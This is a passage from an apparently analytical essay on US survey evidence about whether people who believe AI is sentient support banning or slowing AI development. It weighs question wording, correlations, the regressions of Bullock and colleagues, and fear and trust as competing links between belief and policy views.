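The answer options account for some of the gap. AIMS respondents chose from three degrees of agreement, three of disagreement, or "No opinion", and the published percentages exclude those who chose "No opinion". The other survey had a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, plus "I don't know". About 28% of the public neither agreed nor disagreed with a government ban. If they had been forced to choose and had split the way everyone else did, support would have been 43%. If all of them had agreed, it would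 have been 59%, still below the lowest AIMS figure from 2023. So the wording or context of the questions must also have contributed to the gap.

People who see several policies together may treat a ban as the extreme choice and support regulation instead. But because of the random selection, fewer than half of the people who rated the ban would have seen the statement about immediate regulation. The AIMS supplement also offered milder policies, including campaigns and regulation to slow AI, yet it found more support for the sentience ban than the main survey did.

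The wording is a more promising explanation. The AIMS question is about a global ban, which should appeal to people who worry about falling behind China, while the question in the other survey is about what governments should do. People may also object to government force more than to the goal. In that second survey, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, while 31% agreed and 41% disagreed with a government ban.

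The proposed bans also cover different things. Subjective experience includes seeing and hearing, so some respondents may have thought that banning machines that can see goes too far. "Sentient robots/AIs" may remind people of film androids that turn on their makers, while "subjective experience" is a philosophical term without that association.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may have been weaker in the second survey. Both surveys used agree-disagree statements, but in the second, 70% of the public rejected the idea that governments should never regulate AI with subjective experience.

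Nobody has randomly assigned people to the two sets of wording, so we don't know how much each difference affects the results. For now, the claim that most Americans want sentient AI regulated has better support than the claim that most want it banned, which depends heavily on the AIMS wording.

### Why a sentience ban is different

Most of the proposals would restrict AI based on how fast it advances or how capable it becomes, but a sentience ban would restrict it based on whether it can feel. A company could keep building more capable systems under a sentience ban if they felt nothing. It could also build a system that suffers without breaking a ban on smarter-than-human AI, as long as the system was no smarter than humans.

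People can support a ban on sentient AI while being certain that no AI is sentient, just as they can support a ban on human cloning without thinking that anyone has been cloned. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, has called for a preventive moratorium until 2050 on research that could create artificial experience. Supporters need only think that sentient AI might be possible, and perhaps not even that, since banning something impossible has no downside.

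Respondents' understanding of the ban also depends on whether they think current AI is sentient. Someone who thinks no existing AI is sentient would see the ban as a precaution that leaves current products alone, while someone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient could take it to mean withdrawing ChatGPT, or could think it comes too late. Two people who both agree with the ban may therefore have very different policies in mind, and people who believe current AI is sentient might reject the ban because they take it to be more drastic. A weak or negative link between believing that AI is sentient and supporting the ban would therefore not show that believers are unconcerned about AI development. The same problem affects the AIMS index of caution about sentient AI, which includes the ban question.

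Other AIMS proposals contain the word "ban" but would protect AI from people. In 2023, 56.0% of respondents supported a global ban on developing applications that put the welfare of robots/AIs at risk, 49.2% supported a ban on using sentient AI in medical experiments without its consent, and 47.9% supported a ban on using sentient AI for labor without its consent. These bans would limit what companies can do with AI, but someone could support all three and still want AI development to go faster.

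People can also want all AI slowed without having any view on sentience, for example because they worry about jobs. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said protecting US workers should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press, in a story run by the Los Angeles Times, that his main concern was losing his job, and he imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. CBS News reports that in its survey, worry that AI will take jobs was especially pronounced among those who thought the government should restrict AI.

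## Whether people who see AI as sentient back restrictions more often

No published table for any country appears to compare support for slowing or banning AI between people who say some AI is already sentient and people who don't. Researchers have asked the same respondents both questions, most directly in the 2023 AIMS supplement, but have reported the answers to each question separately.

The closest published results are about how much of a mind people see in AI, and they don't suggest that people who see more of one want more restrictions. In the supplement, people who attributed more mind to large language models were less cautious about AI developments, as measured by an index that includes the sentience ban. There was no link in the 2021 wave. Both results come from broad indexes, and neither isolates the belief that AI is sentient.

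### Two clusters of opinion in the 2023 supplement

Pauketat and colleagues correlated the supplement's indexes, each an average of several related questions, and found two clusters. In the risk cluster, people who saw AI as a danger to humanity's existence also tended to find it threatening and to support bans. In the morality cluster, people who attributed a mind to AI also tended to trust it, feel positive emotions toward it (such as awe and excitement) and care about how people treat it. People who scored high in one cluster tended to score low in the other.

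| Opinion | Place in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Mind perception of large language models | Morality cluster |
| Ban on developing sentience in AI | Risk cluster, as one of three bans in the caution index |
| A "bill of rights" for sentient AI | Goes with the morality cluster |
| AI should be subservient to humans | No clear relation to either cluster |
| Campaigns, regulation or a pause to slow AI | Not in any index |
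| Bans on smarter-than-human AI and its data centers | Not in any index |
| Some existing AI is sentient; ChatGPT is sentient | Not in any index |

The last three rows contain the most direct questions about sentience and about slowing AI, but the published description of the clusters doesn't show which cluster any of them belongs to.

That account gives the direction of the link between mind perception and caution but not its size. In a sample of about 1,100 people, a correlation of only 0.06 in either direction would be statistically significant, even though differences in mind perception would then account for less than half a percent of the variation in caution. The link could therefore be real but too weak to help much in predicting a person's views on policy.

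It could also come from parts of the indexes unrelated to sentience. Two of the three bans in the caution index are about altering people (AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids), and 12 of the 14 capacities in the mind perception index are not feelings or emotions. Suppose that each of those 12 capacities had a correlation of −0.1 with support for the sentience ban, while the two feeling capacities each had a correlation of +0.3. If the ratings all varied equally widely, the mind perception index would correlate negatively with support, because the 12 negative values add up to −1.2 and the two positive ones to only +0.6. This would happen even though people who think AI has feelings were more likely than others to back the ban.

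Some of the 14 capacities, such as being friendly with humans, probably make AI look safe, while others, such as seeking power, probably make it look dangerous. Experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) found that describing an AI as autonomous increased perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did.

Habitual agreement with survey items is a less likely explanation for the negative link, because people who agree with every ban and rate every capacity highly would push the correlation up. The data may show some of this habit. People who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk in AI and also trusted it more, even though risk and trust were negatively correlated. If habitual agreement did affect the results, the real link between mind perception and caution is more negative than the published one.

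People with no opinion could instead lower the correlation. In the main survey's indexes, each ban they decline to judge counts as 4 out of 7, below the 2024 national sample's average caution score of 4.8. If they also left their mind ratings near the middle of the scale, they would appear less cautious than average and slightly more inclined to see a mind in AI. But given the spread of answers in the 2024 data, even if 15% of respondents did this, the resulting correlation would be no stronger than about −0.02.

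### No link in 2021

In the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that caution was not correlated with the moral consideration of sentient AI, which covers mind perception as well as AI rights and inclusion in the moral circle. Given that year's effective sample of 942, any correlation was presumably between −0.06 and 0.06. Caution did rise with perceived threat, so the caution index could detect a link with other attitudes.

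In 2021, people who were more cautious were also less likely to expect AI welfare to be an important issue, or advocacy for AI to be necessary, in an imagined future where sentient AI was widespread. Caution was largely unrelated to their other forecasts about that future, such as those about cruelty and the exploitation of AI for labor.

The supplement overstates the earlier evidence when it says that each wave of AIMS suggests a link between more caution and less moral consideration. In 2021, caution was linked to two forecasts, not to people's present moral attitudes. The main 2023 report relies on changes in national averages, some of which were not statistically significant. The evidence that the same people hold both attitudes comes mostly from the supplement.

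Several things could explain why mind perception was unrelated to caution in 2021 but negatively related to it in 2023. ChatGPT came out in between, and people who found it impressive may also have found it reassuring. The supplement also changed the questions, asking about large language models instead of "robots/AIs" and adding ten capacities to the original four, including "maintaining human-safe goals" and "upholding human values". People who think AI already has human-safe goals have a reason to be less cautious, whatever they think about its feelings.

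An analyst could test the second explanation by recalculating the supplement's correlation with only the original four capacities, and then with only the two about feeling. If the negative link disappeared, the added capacities would be the likely cause. If it remained, the cause would more likely be the passage of time, the switch from robots to language models, or the supplement's focus on risk.

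Another result from the 2021 survey bears on sentience but is hard to interpret. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that most people important to them think robots/AIs cannot have feelings. Those who agreed more were more cautious about AI in a regression that also included demographic traits and other psychological tendencies. If people tend to share the views of those around them, this fits the idea that people who deny AI has feelings are more cautious. But those who agreed more also showed more moral concern for AI, which would be surprising if they thought it felt nothing. Pauketat and colleagues call the result ambiguous and note that a single question is an unreliable measure. Since respondents also rated the bans on an agreement scale, a habit of agreeing with statements could also have created the link with caution.

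### Indirect evidence from later AIMS data

The main 2023 report gives trends, averages and regional comparisons, but not correlations between attitudes. Comparing the national and Prolific samples in the 2024 data provides indirect evidence about those correlations. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between the samples on each index came from differences in how often people interact with AI or read and watch material about it. Prolific users do this more, and in their model this difference alone would put Prolific users about 1.4 points above the national sample on mind perception (out of 100) and 0.07 points below it on caution (out of 7).

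People with more exposure to AI therefore tend to see more mind in it and to be slightly less cautious about it. This would lower the correlation between the two attitudes, which is the direction the supplement found. The effect is weak, though, and two attitudes can both be related to exposure yet unrelated to each other among people with equal exposure.

Other analyses of AIMS data include belief in AI sentience or support for restrictions, but not both. In *World-making for a future with sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) found that mind perception had significant effects on all the forecasts they studied about a future with sentient AI, but predicting how people will treat AI is different from wanting to restrict it. Bullock and co-authors ran a regression on support for AI policy, but they didn't include belief in sentience as a predictor.

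### A second survey that asked both questions

Dreksler and colleagues asked the same US adults and AI researchers about both AI subjective experience and regulation. They suggest that expecting AI with subjective experience could lead some people to perceive more risk and demand more regulation, but their main paper reports the forecasts and policy views separately. They also ran exploratory regressions with age, gender, AI use, political views and religiosity as predictors. They acknowledge that their findings can't distinguish whether people support regulation out of concern about harm to humans, concern about harm to AI, or general caution.

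In the study, researchers and the public had similar timelines for AI with subjective experience but disagreed about policy. Researchers were, if anything, less inclined than the public to think that such AI will never exist, yet a much larger share of them opposed a government ban. So at least between these groups, expecting AI to have subjective experience isn't associated with support for a ban. But researchers differ from the public in many other ways, including having careers that a ban could disrupt, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people within either group who expect subjective experience sooner are more likely to support one.

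The individual answers could show whether the forecast is correlated with support for the ban. Roughly 410 members of the public would have rated the ban, so a correlation stronger than about 0.1 would be distinguishable from chance. An analyst could use the fitted probability curves to combine the answers of people who gave probabilities with those of people who gave years.

The survey also presented its blocks of questions in random order, so some people estimated the chance of AI with subjective experience before they saw the policy statements and others after. Comparing these groups would show whether making the estimate first changes support for a ban, and so whether the questionnaire helps create a link between the belief and policy views. It wouldn't show whether the belief itself affects those views, because both groups presumably hold similar beliefs.

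### How far separate percentages can go

Even without a cross-tabulation, readers can work out which combinations of answers the published percentages allow. In the main 2023 survey, 18.8% of respondents said some existing AI is sentient, and 61.5% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Only the 61.5% figure excludes people who had no opinion.

If everyone had an opinion on the ban, both percentages would describe the same people. Of every 100, about 19 would believe AI is sentient and about 61 or 62 would support the ban. All the believers could be among the 38 or 39 people who don't support the ban, or all could be among its supporters, so support among believers could be anything from 0 to 100%.

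Support among everyone else must be between 52.6% and 75.7%, a narrower range than for believers because the group is much larger. It is lowest if all 18.8 believers support the ban, which leaves 42.7 supporters among the other 81.2 people. It is highest if no believers support it, so all 61.5 supporters are among those 81.2 people.

The table also shows how these limits change if 15% of respondents had no opinion on the ban, which is close to the 2021 average of 14.94% for the three bans in the caution index. In this case, 85 people in 100 gave an opinion, and about 52 of those 85 supported the ban.

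| | Everyone has an opinion | 15% have no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Support among believers | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Support among everyone else | 52.6–75.7% | 50.6–79.0% |
| Ban supporters who do not say AI is sentient now | At least 69% | At least 64% |
| Correlation between the two yes/no answers | −0.61 to 0.38 | −0.67 to 0.42 |

(The percentages of support leave out people with no opinion, and the limits in the last column assume that believers can be concentrated among the people who have one.)

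The third row is the most informative. Even if everyone who says some AI is sentient now supports the sentience ban, about two-thirds or more of the ban's supporters do not say this. Most supporters must therefore have another reason, such as wanting to prevent sentient AI from being built in the future. Many of them could be among the 39% who are not sure whether any AI is sentient now, so they don't necessarily reject the idea.

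The correlation can't exceed about 0.38 because many more people support the ban than believe AI is sentient. Even if every believer backed the ban, more than half of everyone else would too. If no believer backed it, the correlation would be stronger but negative, at −0.61. A published correlation of 0.2 would therefore be about half of the highest possible value, so calling it small by the usual benchmarks would be misleading.

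These limits are even less informative about people who firmly deny that AI is sentient, who made up 42.2% of the sample. Support among them could be anywhere from about 9% to 100%, even if everyone had an opinion on the ban. So the separate percentages can't show whether support for the ban differs among believers, people who say "no", and people who are not sure.

### The cross-tabulation that the open data allow

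Anyone can calculate an actual result to replace these wide limits, because the Sentience Institute has published the individual AIMS answers on Mendeley Data, an online archive for research data. The supplement is the best place to start. These are the relevant variables.

| Code | What the question asks |
|---|---|
| F1 | Is any existing AI sentient? |
| F11 | Could AI ever be sentient? |
| chatGPTsentient | Is ChatGPT sentient? |
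| MP1, MP2 | How much can large language models experience emotions and have feelings? |
| PMC1 | Support for a global ban on developing sentience in AI |
| RS4 | Support for public campaigns to slow AI development |
| RS5, RS6 | Support for, and opposition to, regulation that slows AI development |
| RS7, RS8 | Support for bans on smarter-than-human AI and on the data centers to train it |
| YG3, YG4 | Support for a six-month pause, with supporters' or critics' arguments |
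| AID5 | Is AI developing too fast? |

The simplest useful table would have a row for each of the three answers to F1 and show the percentage of each group that agrees with RS5. Repeating it with RS6, the reversed question, would check for a tendency to agree with any statement. Repeating it with PMC1 would show whether the groups respond differently to a ban on AI sentience than to slowing AI in general.

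It would also help to run the analysis with MP1 and MP2 in place of F1. Those two ratings are only about emotions and feelings, so the results would show whether the supplement's negative correlation hides a positive link between seeing feelings in AI and supporting the sentience ban.

A single survey could detect only a fairly large difference in support between believers and everyone else. The main 2023 sample has about 220 believers, of whom perhaps 190 had an opinion on the ban. With that many, the smallest difference distinguishable from chance would be about 8 points, such as 68% support among believers and 60% among everyone else. The main survey asked both questions in 2021, 2023 and 2024, so combining the three waves would provide about 630 believers and lower the detectable difference to around 5 points. An analyst should compare the two groups within each wave before combining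 the results, because support for the ban rose between waves and the share of believers varied slightly.

A cross-tabulation would show whether respondents who see AI as sentient support restrictions more often than other respondents do. Any difference could still come from careless answers or from a trait that influences both opinions.

### Why rising averages are not evidence of a link

In AIMS, mean mind perception rose between 2021 and 2023, and support for the sentience ban rose from 57.7% to 61.5%. These national averages don't show whether people became more supportive of a ban because they saw more of a mind in AI.

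The 2023 data do not firmly establish that support for the ban increased. Anthis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. This means that if opinion had stayed the same, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time. But Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indexes between the two waves, so four or five would be expected to fall under the limit even if nothing had changed. After a correction that controls the expected share of false positives among significant results, the p-value was about 0.10 and the change was no longer statistically significant.

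A Sentience Institute summary lists a significant increase in support for banning "sentience-related AI technologies". That measure combines several questions, so the increase doesn't establish that support for the sentience ban alone rose. The main 2023 report mentions greater support for these bans only as a change in raw scores and says future data will have to show whether such changes are meaningful.

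The next wave, in late 2024, gave stronger evidence that support had risen. In that wave, 66% of the national sample supported the ban on sentient AI, about 8 points more than in 2021 and a much larger change than sampling error would usually produce. Belief that AI is already sentient stayed about the same over those three years.

New believers could account for only a small part of the earlier rise in support for the ban. The share of believers grew by 0.7 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, which was not a significant change. Even if all the additional believers supported the ban and would otherwise have opposed it, they would account for only 0.7 points of the rise. The other 3.1 points must have come from changes in support among people whose belief stayed the same, or from sampling error.

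Mind perception did increase significantly, so the argument looks stronger if it relies on that measure. However, the increase was especially clear for the belief that AI can think analytically. People impressed by ChatGPT's reasoning may have given higher mind perception ratings without becoming more likely to think AI can suffer.

Even two large and well-established increases wouldn't show that the same people changed both opinions. Suppose a survey reaches 100 people in each of two years.

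| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| See a lot of mind in AI | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, support a ban | 20 (50%) | 27 (54%) |
| See little mind in AI | 60 | 50 |
| Of these, support a ban | 38 (63%) | 35 (70%) |
| Support a ban overall | 58 | 62 |

Mind perception and support for the ban both rise here, yet in each year the people who see a lot of mind in AI are less likely than others to support the ban. An outside event, such as a year of alarming news, has made both groups more supportive, while experience with new products has persuaded more people that AI has a mind. Inferring a link between individuals' opinions from changes in group averages like these is known as the ecological fallacy.

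News coverage may also have influenced the AIMS figures. Respondents reported significantly more exposure to stories and information about AI in 2023 than in 2021, and they felt more threatened by AI. The correlations in the supplement give little support to the idea that people who see AI as sentient back restrictions more often, since people who saw more of a mind in large language models tended to be less cautious.

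## Perceived danger and trust in AI as links between belief and policy

The correlation between believing that AI is sentient and wanting it restricted shows only the belief's combined effects on policy views. If believers fear AI more than other people do but also trust it more, the two effects partly cancel out, and a survey could find almost no link even though the belief influences many people's views.

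The argument that belief increases support through fear has two premises:

1. Seeing a mind in AI makes people think it is more dangerous.
2. Thinking that AI is dangerous makes people want it restricted.

If both premises are true, seeing a mind in AI increases support for restriction, at least by this route. The premises must be causal, because a confounder could produce the same correlations.

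### Whether sentience makes AI seem more dangerous

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group had a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally toward humanity.

But this is a judgment about hypothetical AI, and it doesn't show that people who think current AI is sentient are more afraid of it. In an invented example, Ana and Ben rate AI's danger from 0 to 10. Ana gives AI without feelings a 2 and AI with feelings a 4, while Ben gives them a 6 and an 8. Ana thinks current AI has feelings, so she rates its danger at 4, while Ben thinks it has none, so he rates it at 6. Ana is less afraid of current AI than Ben is, even though both think feelings make AI more dangerous.

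Some people also think that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous but don't support banning it. In total, 31% of the public supported a government ban on such systems. Even if all of them also thought these systems would be more dangerous, another 28% of the public would see the extra danger but not support a ban.

Experiments can test the first premise more directly by giving people different descriptions of the same machine. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous made it seem more threatening to people's safety, resources and identity, and increased support for halting robotics research. In another study it cites, people found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could only think or only feel.

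Their own four experiments varied sentience and autonomy separately. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. In the sentient version, Corion took intense pleasure in a cool breeze, while in the non-sentient version it felt nothing. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when the breeze arrived and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone needed it.

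Participants then rated how harmful AI in general may be, for example to future generations, and indicated whether they supported the three bans in the AIMS caution index (on AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids). In the table, "none" means no statistically significant effect.

| Experiment | Participants | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans |
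|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | – | – | Increase | None |
| 2 | 256 | Increase | Increase | – | – |
| 3 | 741 | None | Decrease | Increase | None |
| 4 | 1,451 | None | None | Increase | None |

Participants clearly took in the descriptions of sentience. In the second experiment, they rated the sentient Corion's capacity for sentience at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 6 for the other version. For the sentient version, perceived harm was about half a point higher on a 7-point scale (0.32 standard deviations), and support for the bans was about 0.6 points higher. But neither effect replicated in the two larger experiments, and in one of them, describing the AI as sentient slightly reduced support for the bans.

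One possible explanation is that people fear sentience mainly because they assume a sentient machine will also act on its own. The second experiment gave no information about Corion's autonomy, and participants rated the sentient version about 37 points higher on autonomy on a 100-point scale. The third and fourth experiments stated whether Corion was autonomous, so participants had less to assume. Pauketat and colleagues favor this explanation and report some exploratory support for it. They also suggest changes in the news as an explanation, since they ran the third experiment after ChatGPT came out. Chance is another possibility, because the second experiment was small.

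If the first explanation is right, the second experiment may be closer to everyday life. Someone who decides that a chatbot has feelings usually hasn't been told that it can't act independently, so they may infer that it can. But the fourth experiment is a problem for this interpretation too, because the 368 participants who read that Corion was both sentient and autonomous did not rate AI as significantly more harmful than the 382 who read that it was neither. In the third experiment, the corresponding groups did differ, but the difference only just reached significance.

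The story may also have kept sentience from seeming threatening. The sentient Corion enjoys a breeze, and every participant read that its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. A sentient machine in that position might attract more sympathy than fear. Because the harm questions were about AI in general, some people may also have changed their minds about Corion but not about other AI. The experiments therefore don't rule out the first premise, but they support it much less consistently for sentience than for autonomy.

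### How strongly perceived danger predicts policy views

The second premise has better evidence. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from the 1,099 respondents to the 2023 AIMS supplement. They combined related questions into scales from 1 to 7.

| Scale | Questions it averages | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown support | Support for public campaigns to slow AI; support for regulation that slows it; opposition to such regulation (reversed) | 4.79 |
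| Ban support | Support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on the data centers to train it, and on AI sentience | 4.71 |
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction; it may harm me, people in the USA, or future generations | 4.56 |
| Trust in AI | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 |
| Trust in AI companies | Trust in companies; whether AI's creators put safety over profits and can control it | 3.34 |
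| Trust in government | Trust in governments; two questions on their power to regulate AI | 4.24 |

The researchers used "seemingly unrelated regressions", which estimate two equations together and allow their errors to be correlated. This suits the data because someone who supports a slowdown more than the model predicts will probably also support bans more than it predicts.

Their first model used only demographic traits, political orientation and exposure to AI as predictors, and explained 8% of the variation in slowdown support and 6% in ban support. The second model added the three kinds of trust, and the third added perceived risk. The table gives the standardized coefficients for these additions.

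| | Second model: slowdown | Second model: bans | Third model: slowdown | Third model: bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant except the 0.05 for trust in AI companies. Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of both outcomes. If two people match on everything else in the model, the one who scores 1.6 points higher on perceived risk would be expected to score almost 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and almost 1 point higher on support for a ban.

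The increases in the last row understate how much perceived risk can predict by itself, because any variation that risk and trust both explain already counts toward trust in the second model. Perceived risk has a simple correlation of 0.60 with slowdown support and 0.64 with ban support, so alone it would account for 36% of the variation in slowdown support and 41% in ban support.

These results don't show that believing AI is sentient makes people want restrictions, because none of the models include belief in AI sentience or mind perception as a predictor. The study supports the second premise but doesn't connect it to the first. The ban scale also includes the sentience ban, so its coefficient of 0.59 partly reflects support for preventing sentient AI. The slowdown scale doesn't mention sentience, so its coefficient of 0.49 is a better guide to opinion about AI development in general.

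The risk questions also cover many kinds of danger. Someone who expects to lose their job to a self-driving truck could agree that AI may harm them personally without thinking that the truck feels anything. The coefficient for perceived risk combines all of these worries. Fear that comes from thinking AI is sentient might affect policy views more or less strongly than the average fear does, but this study can't separate the two.

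Acquiescence probably inflates the coefficient for bans. People who agree with everything would score high on both perceived risk and ban support. They would score lower on slowdown support, which includes a reversed question, and this may partly explain why perceived risk predicts support for bans more strongly than support for a slowdown. Bullock and colleagues tested whether a single factor explained most of the variation in their main measures, as might happen if survey habits dominated the answers. It explained 37%, below the usual warning level of 50%, but they acknowledge that this test is not definitive.

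Perceived danger also correlates with support for bans in other samples. In the four Corion experiments, the correlations between perceived harm and support for bans ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, even though the participants came from Prolific and two of the three bans were different.

These correlations also help explain why autonomy increased perceived harm in the experiments but had no significant effect on support for bans. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. If that correlation arose entirely because perceived harm increases support for bans, support should have risen by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.51), half the effect on perceived harm. The observed difference was 0.12, close to the prediction but too small for an experiment with 254 people to distinguish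 from chance.

The regression results are from 2023, before many respondents had much experience with chatbots.

### Why people who see a mind in AI may trust it

The opposing argument is that seeing a mind in AI makes people like and trust it, and that this trust makes them less likely to want it restricted.

The regressions support the second step, from trust in AI to policy views. In the third model, trust in AI had coefficients of −0.18 for slowdown support and −0.16 for ban support, even with perceived risk held fixed. Acquiescence can't explain these negative links, since people who agree with everything would report both high trust in AI and high support for bans.

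Before the researchers added perceived risk, the coefficients for trust in AI were about twice as large, at −0.37 and −0.39. People who trusted AI also tended to see less risk in it (a correlation of −0.43). Perhaps trusting AI makes it seem safer, in which case the smaller coefficients leave out part of trust's effect on policy views. Or fear of AI may reduce people's trust in it, in which case the larger coefficients for trust include the effect of fear.

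Exposure to AI fits the argument too. In the first model, people who used AI or came across stories about it more often were less supportive of a slowdown, with a coefficient of −0.16. When the researchers added trust, this dropped to 0.04 and was no longer significant. Greater exposure went with greater trust in AI (a correlation of 0.49), so trust could explain why people with more exposure wanted fewer restrictions. (The third model lists 0.16 for exposure, but this and its test statistic are identical to the entries for trust in government. A similar model gives −0.03, so the 0.16 is probably a misprint.)

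The evidence on whether seeing a mind in AI increases trust is less clear, because the effect depends on what people think the mind can do. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults on Prolific how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten were about intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten were about experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for the intelligence items and 12 for the experience items.

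The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice they were told came from ChatGPT, and they could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so the researchers knew how accurate it was. When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time.

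Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. After accounting for attributed intelligence, the researchers found that participants who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as more volatile or biased, and so less reliable about facts.

People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). But they were no more likely to take the advice, and may have been slightly less likely to (−0.10).

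Stated trust is probably more relevant to policy views than advice-taking, because people can oppose regulating chatbots without acting on a chatbot's advice. The AIMS trust scale also measures stated trust, with statements such as "I trust chatbots". The correlation of 0.25 therefore supports the trust argument, although it doesn't show whether people trusted ChatGPT because they thought it could feel or because they thought it was intelligent. Consciousness ratings were associated with both beliefs, but the researchers examined how those beliefs related to advice-taking, not to stated trust.

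A factual quiz may also be a poor test of whether feelings matter to trust, since recalling a country's population doesn't require feelings. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions and found that people trusted a model more when it seemed warm and seemed to understand how they felt. These qualities also made the model seem more human. Competence also increased trust, but didn't make the model seem more human. The effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationship advice. But someone can find a chatbot friendly and understanding without believing it is sentient.

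The way people use AI may also matter. In the study of ChatGPT's advice, people who more often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took its advice less often. More frequent use of ordinary chatbots was not linked to higher consciousness ratings. If companion app users are attached to one kind of AI and wary of another, they might oppose limits on companion apps and still support slowing the companies that build the largest models.

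Both arguments therefore seem better supported for qualities that people associate with sentience than for sentience itself. Autonomy increased perceived danger more consistently than sentience did. Attributing intelligence to an AI predicted taking its advice, but attributing feeling to it did not. In the AIMS supplement, the link between mind perception and trust may also have little to do with sentience, since most of the mind perception index covers abilities other than feeling.

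### How two effects can nearly cancel out

Fear and trust can both play a role, even in the same person. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people had positive and negative attitudes at once toward robots that seemed to have minds. An example shows how this could affect a survey result. It uses invented effects of belief on fear and trust. For the effects of fear and trust on policy views, it uses the coefficients from Bullock and colleagues' third model, treated as if they were causal.

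| Route | Effect of belief | Effect on slowdown support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through perceived risk | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.098 |
| Through trust in AI | 0.3 | −0.18 | −0.054 |
| Both routes together | | | 0.044 |

If belief in AI sentience rises by one standard deviation (SD), perceived risk rises by 0.2 SD, which increases support for a slowdown by 0.098 SD (0.2 × 0.49). Trust also rises by 0.3 SD, which reduces support by 0.054 SD (0.3 × 0.18). Together, these changes increase support by 0.044 SD, or about 0.07 points on the 7-point scale.

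A survey the size of the AIMS supplement would probably miss an effect this small. A survey would need roughly 4,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers with smaller samples might report that belief in sentience is unrelated to slowdown support, although in this example it affects support in two ways.

Slightly different numbers would make the effects cancel out completely. If belief raised perceived risk by 0.1 and trust by 0.27, each route would change slowdown support by about 0.049, in opposite directions. To cancel out, the effect on trust has to be about 2.7 times as large as the effect on perceived risk, because risk predicts slowdown support much more strongly than trust does. For bans, it has to be about 3.7 times as large.

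Seeing ChatGPT as conscious correlates at 0.25 with saying that one trusts it. If belief raised trust by that amount, the resulting trust would reduce support for a slowdown by 0.045. An effect of belief on perceived risk of only 0.09 would offset this. But the 0.25 comes from a different sample and may not be causal, so the calculation shows only that a slight increase in perceived risk could offset a larger increase in trust.

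The result in such a case would also depend heavily on what an analyst held fixed. If risk and trust were otherwise unrelated, four analysts could get four results from the data in the table:

| Held fixed | Coefficient for belief |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.044 |
| Trust in AI | 0.098 |
| Perceived risk | −0.054 |
| Both | 0 |

The third analyst might conclude that belief in sentience reduces support for a slowdown, and the fourth that it makes no difference. Their calculations would be correct, but both would have controlled for a mediator.

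Trust in government shows a similar pattern in the AIMS data. In the second model, people who trusted government more were more supportive of a slowdown (coefficient 0.23). But they also tended to trust AI companies more (correlation 0.50) and AI itself more (0.39), and both of those predicted less support. Multiplying each correlation by its coefficient gives −0.135 for companies (0.50 × −0.27) and −0.144 for AI (0.39 × −0.37). Leaving aside the demographic traits, adding these to 0.23 gives −0.05, which is the simple correlation between trust in government and slowdown support in these data. Looking only at that correlation, one would think trust in government hardly matters.

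Believing AI is sentient could also frighten some people and reassure others. If the belief made 30 of 100 people more supportive of a slowdown and another 30 less supportive by the same amount, average support wouldn't change, even though 60 people had changed their views. To detect such opposing effects, researchers would have to compare different kinds of people, such as companion app users and people who have never used a chatbot. The belief may also affect policy views without changing fear or trust, for example if people want AI slowed for the AI's own sake.

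### Why one survey cannot establish the causal order

Suppose researchers added belief in sentience to the supplement's regressions and the results matched the fear argument's predictions. Believers would see more risk in AI, people who see more risk would want it slowed, and the link between belief and support for a slowdown would disappear when perceived risk was held fixed. At least three explanations would still fit these results.

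| Explanation | What would happen if people stopped believing AI is sentient |
|---|---|
| Belief makes AI seem dangerous, and that makes people want it slowed | They would become less afraid and less supportive of a slowdown |
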